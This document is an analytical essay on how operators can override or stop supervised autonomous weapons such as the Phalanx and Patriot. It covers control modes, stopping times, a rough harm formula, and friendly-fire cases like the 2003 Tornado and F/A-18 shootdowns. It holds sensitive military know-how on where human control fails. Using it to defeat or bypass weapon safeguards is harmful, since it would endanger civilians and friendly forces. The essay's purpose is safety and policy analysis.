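# Physical override and operator intervention as safeguards in supervised autonomous weapons

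## What it means to override an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further instructions once a person has activated it. Many such weapons are supervised by an operator who can stop them. On a warship, for instance, a defensive gun may open fire on an incoming missile by itself while a sailor watches at a console and can stop it. An override is any act by which an operator halts or changes what the weapon is doing after activation. Operators may override a weapon because the situation has changed, or because the weapon has gone wrong and is firing at something nobody meant to hit. In the second case, the override is a safety device, like the emergency stop on a factory machine.

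*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces the arrangement to the 1980s, when the US Army introduced the Patriot air defence missile and the US Navy introduced its Aegis combat system. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, and both can revert quickly to human control.

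The terms used to describe autonomous weapons have never had settled definitions. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, complained that people use the same terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that chooses whom to kill. They would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. That is a sensible way to describe the machine, but an override depends on the operator's role, including what happens if the operator does nothing and whether the operator can still act once the weapon is running.

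### Three kinds of control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sorts weapons by the answers to those questions. A semi-autonomous weapon, also called "human in the loop", attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Scharre's example is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions. It flies for about four and a half minutes and its seeker has a narrow field of view, so the crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar.

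A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself unless an operator, who is said to be "on the loop", stops it. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It detects fast incoming objects and shoots at them without needing human permission (Defense One, 2025).

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without an operator who can watch it and intervene in time, so the human is "out of the loop." Scharre's example is the Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into any radar it finds. Its operators need to know only roughly where enemy radars might be, and they may be unable to recall it after launch.

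The HARM and the Harpy both attack radars, and Scharre points out that they could use the same seeker and targeting software. They differ in whether a person or the weapon selects the radar. The US Department of Defense makes a similar distinction. An operator may select a single target or a particular group of targets, such as one flotilla. Choosing a general class, such as a model of tank, does not count as selecting a target, and by that test neither does choosing "any radar in this valley".

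A weapon can have a human in the loop without having an override. The HARM's crew decides before launch, and afterwards the missile needs no further input. If its seeker proves faulty, the remedy is to stop firing more of them. Once a missile is in flight, its short flight time and narrow field of view are the main protection for bystanders.

A weapon can also move between types. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two fire-control modes in air defence systems. In one, the operator must approve every launch. In the other, the system fires by itself within set parameters while the operator watches and can abort. Crews of the Patriot or Israel's Iron Dome choose the mode according to the threat, and the Aegis system's full automatic mode is for self-defence against anti-ship cruise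 missiles. The same launcher can therefore switch from semi-autonomous to supervised within a day. If it then loses contact with its operator and keeps attacking new targets, it has become fully autonomous, even though nobody chose that.

### The American definition and its two conditions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This includes "operator-supervised" systems, which are designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even when the weapon has failed, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

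That is a stricter standard than "a human can switch it off", partly because the stop has to work even when the weapon is broken. If the stop button's signal passes through a faulty computer, the button may fail too. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables both a system and the protection meant to stop it. If a supervised weapon is open to this kind of failure, its operator can rely on the override only when the rest of the weapon is working.

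The stop also has to come in time. A gun that its crew can stop only after it has emptied its magazine into a friendly aircraft does not meet the definition. The Department sets no figure for "unacceptable", and the threshold presumably varies with the place. Defense One observed that a ship's gun firing over open water is unlikely to hit many bystanders, but the same gun beside a town could hit many more. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it, which depends as much on the weapon's speed as on whether it has a stop control. He compares this to a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where a driver who is free to grab the wheel but has not been paying attention has "merely the illusion of control".

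Both conditions concern design. A weapon may satisfy them while the operator on watch is tired, swamped with alarms, or looking at another screen, so whether the protection exists at any given time depends on the crew as much as the hardware.

### Four ways to stop a ship's gun

Writers often use "intervention" to mean different acts. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, notes in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that scholars have used the idea to cover cancelling, suspending or modifying an attack, overriding the system, and deactivating it in part or completely. Four possible responses to a malfunction need to be distinguished, and a gun like the Phalanx can illustrate them all.

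When the crew runs the gun in a mode that requires consent for each target, it does not fire unless the operator approves. Withholding approval is not strictly an override, because there is nothing under way to halt. Doing nothing is safe in this mode, provided that the mechanism that holds the gun back is sound. However, SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run in the supervised mode, since they are the last line of defence. In that mode, the gun fires if the operator does nothing.

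**Aborting one attack.** Now suppose the gun is in its automatic mode and starts firing at a track that the operator recognises as a friendly helicopter. The operator calls off that engagement, but the gun remains on and will fire at the next object that meets its criteria. The operator cannot stop rounds already fired, though some guided missiles can be steered away in flight. If the fault lies in how the gun classifies what its radar detects, aborting the attack does not correct it.

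**Deactivating the system.** The operator uses the controls to shut the gun down, or at least to take it out of automatic mode. This stops the whole series of mistakes, but it also leaves the ship without its last defence, perhaps while a real missile is on the way. Deactivation still depends on the controls and the software behind them.

**Physically disabling it.** A crew member cuts the power to the gun or blocks its firing circuit. Of the four methods, only this one does not rely on the gun's software, so it is the only one likely to work on a gun that no longer responds to commands. Someone has to be close enough to do it. Scharre notes that the supervised weapons of 2016 were on crewed ships and vehicles or on occupied bases, where people could reach them and the control link was a wire.

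"The operator can override it" is an incomplete description of any weapon. An operator who can abort single attacks but cannot reach the power supply has a reasonable chance of stopping an attack on a misidentified target, but a poor chance of stopping a weapon whose computer is corrupted.

### The human as fail-safe

Stopping a weapon is only part of what people do in an attack. Scharre distinguishes three roles. As *essential operator*, a person does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. As *moral agent*, a person judges whether the attack is right, for example whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As *fail-safe*, a person stands ready to change or halt the weapon's operation if the weapon begins to fail or if changed circumstances make the attack inappropriate.

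In one episode from the Kosovo war, a single airman filled all of these roles within seconds. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia with a bomb that the weapons officer steered remotely, using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. The weapon would not have been accurate without the officer's steering. The officer also judged that a church was not worth hitting, and called off an attack based on bad information.

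Automation separates these roles. A satellite-guided bomb doesn't need its crew to steer it accurately, but they could still call it off if they had a data link and a view of the target. Scharre's main example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its radars find and track the incoming rounds, and its software marks off a zone around each friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. In theory it could do the whole job alone, but its designers kept a person in the loop, who checks that the target really is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and then presses a button.

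Override as a protection against malfunction belongs to the fail-safe role, and its promise is modest. Scharre concedes that the operator may not realise that a weapon is failing until after it has done something wrong. The first mistaken shot may be beyond anyone's power to prevent. What the operator can do is keep it from becoming the first of twenty. (Engineers also use "fail-safe" for a weapon that attacks nothing new when it loses its link to the operator. That is a property of the machine, and a weapon can have it with no attentive human anywhere.)

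### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines "failure" as any loss of intended function or any inability of the system to perform as intended, which covers far more than broken parts. Some of the causes it lists are faults in the weapon, such as malfunctions and coding errors. Others are enemy actions, which include jamming signals, spoofing (feeding the sensors false data), setting out decoys, hacking the system, and tampering with its parts before delivery. Failures can also result from human error, badly designed controls, or degraded communications. An unforeseen situation on the battlefield can also produce the wrong result even when every component works as designed.

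That last kind is hard to test for. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software. Scharre reports that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced ordinary coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines, which would still leave 100 to 500 in a program of a million lines. Most would be harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

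The main outcome to avoid is an unintended engagement, which is an attack on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target. The Department asks for weapons that do their job with an acceptable level of this risk. It does not ask for zero risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. It also counts a *perceived* loss of function as a failure. Operators can act only on what their screens show, so they will sometimes shut down a weapon that is working properly.

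An override offers limited protection against operator error, which is also on the list. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and emitting a civilian signal. The crew could have stopped the attack, but they were under stress and expecting to be attacked, and they mistook the airliner for a diving warplane.

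### Supervised weapons in service

Air defence systems are by far the largest group of weapons with a supervised mode, ranging from close-in guns to long-range missiles. Their rules for choosing targets can be quite simple. For example, the Phalanx checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within upper and lower limits that the crew can adjust.

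A second family, active protection systems such as Israel's Trophy, is carried on armoured vehicles and fires at incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles. SIPRI found that these systems act too fast for a human to approve or even supervise individual shots, although a crew inside the vehicle can shut the system down. Only two of the four acts described above, deactivation and physical disabling, are therefore of any use, so the term "supervised" overstates the crew's control.

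Robotic sentry guns are rarer, and they are more troubling because their makers built them mainly for use against people. SIPRI counted three models in 2017, two South Korean and one Israeli. All three could detect and track targets automatically and potentially engage them.

The number of countries that own supervised weapons is uncertain. In 2016 Scharre wrote that at least 30 had defensive systems with a supervised mode, drawing on a list he and Horowitz had published the year before. In 2017 SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type, and active protection systems in 10. SIPRI's count is higher because it covered a broader category. Both counts are now close to a decade old, and the spread of cheap attack drones since then has given armies a strong reason to acquire more supervised weapons.

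The Bullfrog, a robotic turret made by the American firm Allen Control Systems, is a product of that demand. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose it for a drone defence system mounted on two light vehicles. The Army and Navy already use it, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The Marines' version aims a belt-fed machine gun that fires up to 850 rounds a minute.

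Published accounts disagree about what kind of weapon the Bullfrog is. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* describes software that finds and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator who must approve the shot. That is a semi-autonomous weapon. Vishal Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* for the defence publisher Janes, calls it fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which would make it a supervised autonomous weapon. A remark by the company's chief strategy officer, Brice Cooper, partly explains the disagreement. He told Wired, in comments repeated in Futurism's *Computer Vision Murder*, that the gun is "fully autonomous-capable" and that the firm is waiting for the government to determine its needs. If so, letting the gun fire unless an operator intervenes, instead of only after an operator approves,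 would require a change of policy and probably of settings, but not of the turret itself.

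## How much harm is done before the weapon stops

The risk of using a weapon depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. An override does little to make failure less likely and often comes too late to prevent the first wrong attack, but it can limit how many follow. Scharre therefore judges autonomous weapons by their damage potential, and he names several factors that determine it.

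The first is inherent hazard, the harm that one mistake can do, which depends on the task and the surroundings. A faulty toaster burns the bread, while a faulty self-driving car can kill someone, and is more likely to do so on a crowded street than on a closed track. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser. Scharre adds that a weapon built to attack people is, other things being equal, more dangerous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

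Stopping time runs from the start of the failure until the weapon can do no further harm. It includes any delay in the communications link and the time the operator takes to realise something is wrong, choose a remedy and carry it out. More can go wrong during that time. Reuters reported that in a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an unmanned boat stalled, and while officials were still trying to fix the software, a second unmanned boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck.

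A weapon's rate of attack, ammunition supply and reach determine how much harm it can do before it stops. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if no human supervises either. Reach matters because a weapon that covers more ground comes across more things it could mistake for a target. The number of identical weapons in use also matters, since a flaw in one is probably present in all of them.

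### A rough formula

Scharre gives no equation. The one below is a simplification made here for illustration, and it covers a single weapon attacking at a steady rate:

**harm ≈ h × the smaller of m and (r × T)**

Here *h* is the harm done by each attack, *m* is the number of attacks the weapon can make before it runs out of ammunition or targets, *r* is the number of attacks it makes per second, and *T* is the stopping time in seconds. If nobody stops the weapon, the harm is *h × m*. The value of the override is the harm it prevents, *h × (m − r × T)*. Once *r × T* reaches *m*, the override has no value, because the weapon has already made every attack it can.

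How much harm an operator prevents depends on how the stopping time compares with *m / r*, the time the weapon takes to fire all its ammunition. An operator who stops the weapon in a quarter of that time prevents three quarters of the harm.

Take an imaginary missile battery with 16 interceptors that launches one every five seconds at aircraft it has wrongly classified as hostile. It would need 80 seconds to use them all. If the crew stops it after 20 seconds, it has launched four and 12 remain, so the override has prevented 75 percent of the possible harm. (This counts every missile launched as an attack made. A crew that could divert missiles in flight would do better.)

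The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists a 1,550-round magazine for the Phalanx, the ship's gun from the previous section, and a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft. At that rate, 75 rounds a second, the magazine lasts just under 21 seconds. If a crew took the same 20 seconds to stop the gun, 50 rounds would be left.

| Stopping time | Interceptors launched (of 16) | Harm avoided | Phalanx rounds fired (of 1,550) | Harm avoided |
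|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 94% | 375 | 76% |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 88% | 750 | 52% |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 75% | 1,500 | 3% |
| 60 seconds | 12 | 25% | 1,550 | none |
| 80 seconds | 16 | none | 1,550 | none |

A crew with the same reaction time is therefore a good safeguard on the battery but almost useless on the gun. The table also shows that cutting the stopping time from 20 seconds to 10 prevents two more interceptor launches on the battery, while on the gun it raises the share of harm prevented from almost none to half. A slower rate of fire helps too. Against small boats and similar threats, the gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute, so the magazine lasts 31 seconds and a stop at 20 seconds would leave about a third of the ammunition.

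The gun example is a worst case, because the figures in the table apply to a gun that won't stop firing. The Phalanx normally stops before it is empty. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the gun matches the length of each burst to the type of target to save ammunition, and Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes the 21 seconds of fire as enough for several engagements. If the fault lies in how the gun identifies targets, the crew can act in the pauses between bursts.

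An ordinary machine gun can keep firing after the gunner releases the trigger. *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (Common Dreams, 2021), an opinion piece in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons, describes this as a "runaway gun". The gunner can break the ammunition belt or at least try to point the gun somewhere safe. The article claims that autonomous weapons by definition have no such safeguard, which is true of fully autonomous weapons but not of a supervised gun with a crew beside it. Its claim that a weapon need not be defective to behave like a runaway gun is more convincing. Software that works as its designers intended can still repeat one bad decision very quickly.

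The formula also treats every attack as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If a gun fires at one helicopter, the first second of fire may destroy it, and stopping the gun after that protects only those behind the helicopter. In a tense standoff between two navies, the first missile could start a war even if the crew stopped the other 15 from launching. An override is most useful when the harm would come from many separate attacks, such as when a battery fires on a series of passing aircraft.

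A failing weapon can also do harm without attacking anybody. Scharre, crediting the point to the disarmament researcher John Borrie, says an armed machine that no longer responds to commands is like a mad guard dog. Troops would have to stay out of the area around it.

### Four ways to attack a radar

To separate the effect of human control from that of the technology, Scharre adds two hypothetical drones to his comparison of the HARM and the Harpy. Both drones fire missiles and return, but one is semi-autonomous and the other fully autonomous. He then supposes that all four weapons have the same targeting software fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

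A HARM can hit the wrong object only if that object is within the seeker's narrow view during the missile's short flight. If that happens, the missile hits one wrong target, and the crew can decline to launch more.

Like a HARM, a Harpy destroys at most one target, so one mistake does about the same harm if the warheads are of similar size. But a Harpy can search for over 30 times as long as a HARM can fly, and over a much wider area, so it is far more likely to find something to attack by mistake. If the operators have launched ten when the first dives into a friendly radar, nine others with the same fault may still be searching, and the operators may be unable to recall them.

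The semi-autonomous drone could patrol just as widely. When it found a radar, it would send the data to a controller, perhaps with a picture of the target and its surroundings, which Scharre says would need relatively little bandwidth. It would launch a missile like the HARM only after the controller approved. The controller might still approve one bad target because of the faulty software, but could then refuse further approvals, so the drone would keep identifying bad targets without hitting them. Its damage potential is therefore close to the HARM's, despite its much greater range.

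The fully autonomous drone carries several missiles and might stay up for eight to 24 hours, roaming over thousands of miles. Since nobody can intervene, the stopping time is the rest of the mission. If the drone meets enough objects that trigger the fault, *r × T* will exceed *m*, and the harm will be limited only by the number of missiles it carries.

A weapon's rate of attack depends on how quickly it can fire and how often it encounters something it classifies as a target. A ship's gun under a missile raid is limited by how quickly it can fire. A drone over a thinly populated area might encounter only one candidate an hour, so even a slow operator with a working link could prevent most of the harm. An override could therefore be most useful on roaming weapons that attack infrequently, but these are also the most likely to be out of contact.

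Commanders would also use the two weapons differently. Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, because it can't come back. A commander might send a recoverable drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. Scharre argues that if the drone is fully autonomous and armed, the commander may have handed over the decision to start hostilities as well as the choice of target. Even without malfunctioning, the drone could attack a genuine enemy radar when nobody wanted it attacked.

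In 2016 Scharre could write that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) relays a New York Times report of what appears to be the war in Ukraine's first documented attack by a fully autonomous weapon that chose its own target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its software selected propane tanks of a type it had been trained to identify. The drone missed them, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage. Like the Harpy, the drone could attack only once, which limited the harm it could do, but no operator could have limited it further after launch.

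### One flaw in many weapons

People often make mistakes in battle, but they rarely all make the same one. If 100 gunners each have a 1 percent chance of misjudging a certain kind of aircraft, on average one of them will get it wrong, and the chance that all 100 will is negligible. If they are replaced with 100 copies of one program that has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes it misjudge that aircraft, the average is still one error per hundred. But there is now a 1 percent chance that every gun that detects such an aircraft will fire at it, and a 99 percent chance that none will make this error.

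Scharre adds up the damage potential of all weapons of a type that are operating at once, because they could fail together. An autonomous weapon that fails less often than a human gunner could therefore still be the more dangerous choice. He calls the worst outcome mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. An enemy who discovered a shared flaw would have strong reason to trigger it in all of the weapons at once.

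If weapons that share a flaw fail hours or days apart, the first crew to recognise the problem can warn the others, who may then switch off their weapons before those fail too. If the same trigger reaches every weapon in the same minute, each crew has to work out for itself what is happening, and an operator supervising 20 weapons has to stop all 20. Unless a single command halts them all, the last weapon will take much longer to stop than the first.

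The US Navy had a mild case of this problem in May 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal account reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, sailors were launching 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril, when the boats rejected the sailors' inputs and idled. Stopping was the safer way to fail, but the boats still became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and towing them to shore took until nine the next morning. A shared fault in target selection would have left far less time to intervene.

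Weapons can also set each other off, as automated trading programs can. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes, after a large automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs. Investigators still dispute the exact causes. Stock exchanges responded with "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices fall too fast. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said he saw no equivalent in war. An exchange has authority over every trader on it, but an operator can stop only one side's weapons, and doing so while the enemy's are still firing may be suicidal.

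### Why failures have to be expected

The main argument that testing can't remove these faults beforehand comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's book on nuclear plants, aircraft and other hazardous technology. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, with "no slack or buffer or give between two items". That definition of tight coupling is quoted in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Complexity causes unexpected failures, and tight coupling spreads them before anyone can step in. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they follow from the design, though they may still be rare.

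Perrow's best-known case is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a necessary valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but the core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

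The reactor operators were trained, awake, and free to operate any control in the plant. They were slow because they could not tell what was wrong, and they made some mistakes in the meantime. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and ground control still needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange instrument readings. Estimating a weapon's stopping time from how long it takes to press a button is therefore far too optimistic, at least for failures that are hard to recognise. But a weapon's operator often has an easier task, because a gun without power is harmless even if nobody understands the fault, whereas the reactor kept producing heat after it shut down and needed active cooling.

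Scharre uses coupling to explain what a human in the loop adds. A person who must approve every attack has time after each one to notice a mistake, so a single failure does not become a series. Supervised weapons allow no such time, or only the few seconds before the next shot (five in the missile battery example).

Perrow's theory also suggests that overrides can add risk. A stop control is a form of redundancy, an extra part meant to compensate when another part fails. UNIDIR argues that redundancy can cause accidents, since each extra part can itself fail or interact with the rest in unforeseen ways. It can also encourage people to take more risks. A commander who believes that the crew can always stop the gun may leave it in automatic mode near a busy airport, where nobody would have put a gun without a stop control. If the override is slow, trusting it has made matters worse. This risk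 is a reason to measure stopping times honestly, but it hardly justifies leaving out the switch.

### One in ten thousand

A simpler reason to expect failures is that weapons in a large war make an enormous number of decisions. Scharre imagines telling officials that tests have confirmed a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side in each encounter. At that rate, the expected number of mistakes is 100 in a million encounters and 500 in five million, even though 99.99 percent sounds safe.

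The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, studied the use of the Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot batteries, so the board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. Over the same 30 days, the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target, even a very accurate system may have about as many false targets as real ones.

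The result depends greatly on what counts as an encounter. If the error rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to each flight, 41,000 flights produce about four mistakes. If it applies each time a battery observes an aircraft, the same flights produce hundreds. Patriots actually shot down two aircraft, so either their error rate per observation was far lower than in Scharre's example, or repeated observations of the same aircraft did not each add a new chance of error. Scharre's estimate of hundreds shows how small error rates add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular weapon.

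The true rate is also hard to find out. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later. The problem is worse with a weapon, because an enemy will look for the situations that the testers missed.

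### The submarine objection

Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations and credit their record to thorough training, constant attention to what might go wrong, and a habit of learning from near misses. Air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews are common examples. If a military could handle autonomous weapons the same way, failures might be so rare that the override would seldom be needed.

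The US Navy's submarine safety record is the best evidence for this view. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that controls the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost only one submarine since then, the USS Scorpion in 1968 with 99 men aboard, and had never lost one certified under the programme.

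Scharre accepts SUBSAFE's safety record but doubts that others could copy it. The submarine service is a small and unusual community, and most of the US military does not work that way. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon in many services and countries to the programme's standards. He also notes that SUBSAFE has reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

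UNIDIR argues that high reliability depends on vigilant people close to the machinery, but an autonomous weapon may operate largely apart from them. Safety also competes with other aims. A commander may prefer to keep radio silence and preserve surprise rather than maintain a link that lets an operator shut the weapon down. A weapon that behaves predictably is easier to supervise but also easier for the enemy to counter.

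These replies are persuasive about autonomous weapons in general, but less persuasive about any particular weapon. A rich navy with a few dozen identical guns on its own ships might well achieve something like the submariners' record. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time" is also hard to refute, since an accident can always follow a long safe period. But the objection doesn't make the override unnecessary. An organisation obsessed with what might go wrong would be the least likely to remove it, because the override limits the harm from whatever failures remain after reliability has improved.

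Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both schools concentrate on how militaries operate their systems and neglect how they acquire them. Militaries often hire contractors to write the software and give its users little say, so flaws can be in place before a crew ever sees the weapon. SUBSAFE does begin with design, but a submarine's hull and pipework are easier to certify than a large piece of software. Teams of NASA engineers reduced the errors in the space shuttle's code to zero by working through about 500,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, and Scharre considers NASA's method unworkable on that scale.

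## How operators notice a failure and decide to intervene

An operator can press a stop button in about a second, but first has to see a sign that something is wrong, recognise it as a failure of the weapon, and choose a response. These steps usually take up most of the operator's part of the stopping time, and an operator who doesn't complete all of them won't press the button.

### From the first sign to the stop

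The sign of a failure may come after hours of nothing happening. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes an email from Major General Michael Vane, then head of the US Army's air defence centre, describing a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence, argues that people cannot stay alert for long when nothing unusual is going on, and that automation makes this worse by giving operators less to do and more indicators to watch.

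Operators can also easily miss a sign of failure if the display presents it badly. When the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a diving warplane, their Aegis display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. According to *Machine Failing*, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch paper, during an encounter that lasted about four minutes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had pushed for an indicator of altitude change in the 1970s and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it.

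Recognising a failure can be harder than seeing a sign of it, because a false target may look exactly like a real one. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. As Scharre recounts, he was right, because satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov could recognise the failure because he knew what a real attack would probably look like, which the warning system did not take into account.

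Constant equipment faults give a crew good reason to distrust its screens, but they may also make a serious fault harder to notice, because the crew can't treat every fault as an emergency. On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18F and almost hit another, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found key systems had been failing for weeks beforehand.

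Once operators know that something is wrong, they still have to work out what the machine is doing and which control will help. Hawley says that people who have been watching a system instead of running it are slower to detect trouble and take over, and that their skills fade with disuse. Their choices may also be crude. The Patriot's automatic mode gives its crew few points at which to influence an engagement, so they must either let the system run or take it out of that mode. Operators can usually act on their decision quickly if the control is within reach, unless they need permission from a headquarters they can barely contact.

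### The British Tornado

The Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best evidence on how these steps go wrong in combat. Its crews could run it in semi-automatic mode, where they approved each shot, or in automatic mode, where they watched and were ready to stop it.

Hawley says the engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it could mistake many more things for a target. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army gained great confidence in it.

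At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. (Scharre gives the date as 24 March.) The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

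An identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system should have caught the mistake. The battery sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. This battery sent its encrypted signal and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also replied to a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have that code loaded. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted system had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

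The battery still needed a person's approval to fire, and the crew gave it after having about one minute to decide. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal also reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

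The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew would not have needed to diagnose the fault. But a missile seemed to be heading for them, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day an American F-16 pilot fired a HARM missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft. The pilot thought the battery was Iraqi. According to the Associated Press, the missile damaged the radar, and there were no reports of American casualties. *Machine Failing* says that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often. This pilot could not override the battery and, in effect, stopped it by force.

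After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it would not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to an order to fire, which the director either did not know or forgot in the rush. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the place where the missile should have been, and probably locked on to a passing US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant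 Nathan White, was killed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in a summary covered by The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. If that account is right, people deliberately decided to fire based on bad information, and a clearer indication of the batteries' mode would not have saved White, though it might have if Hawley is right.

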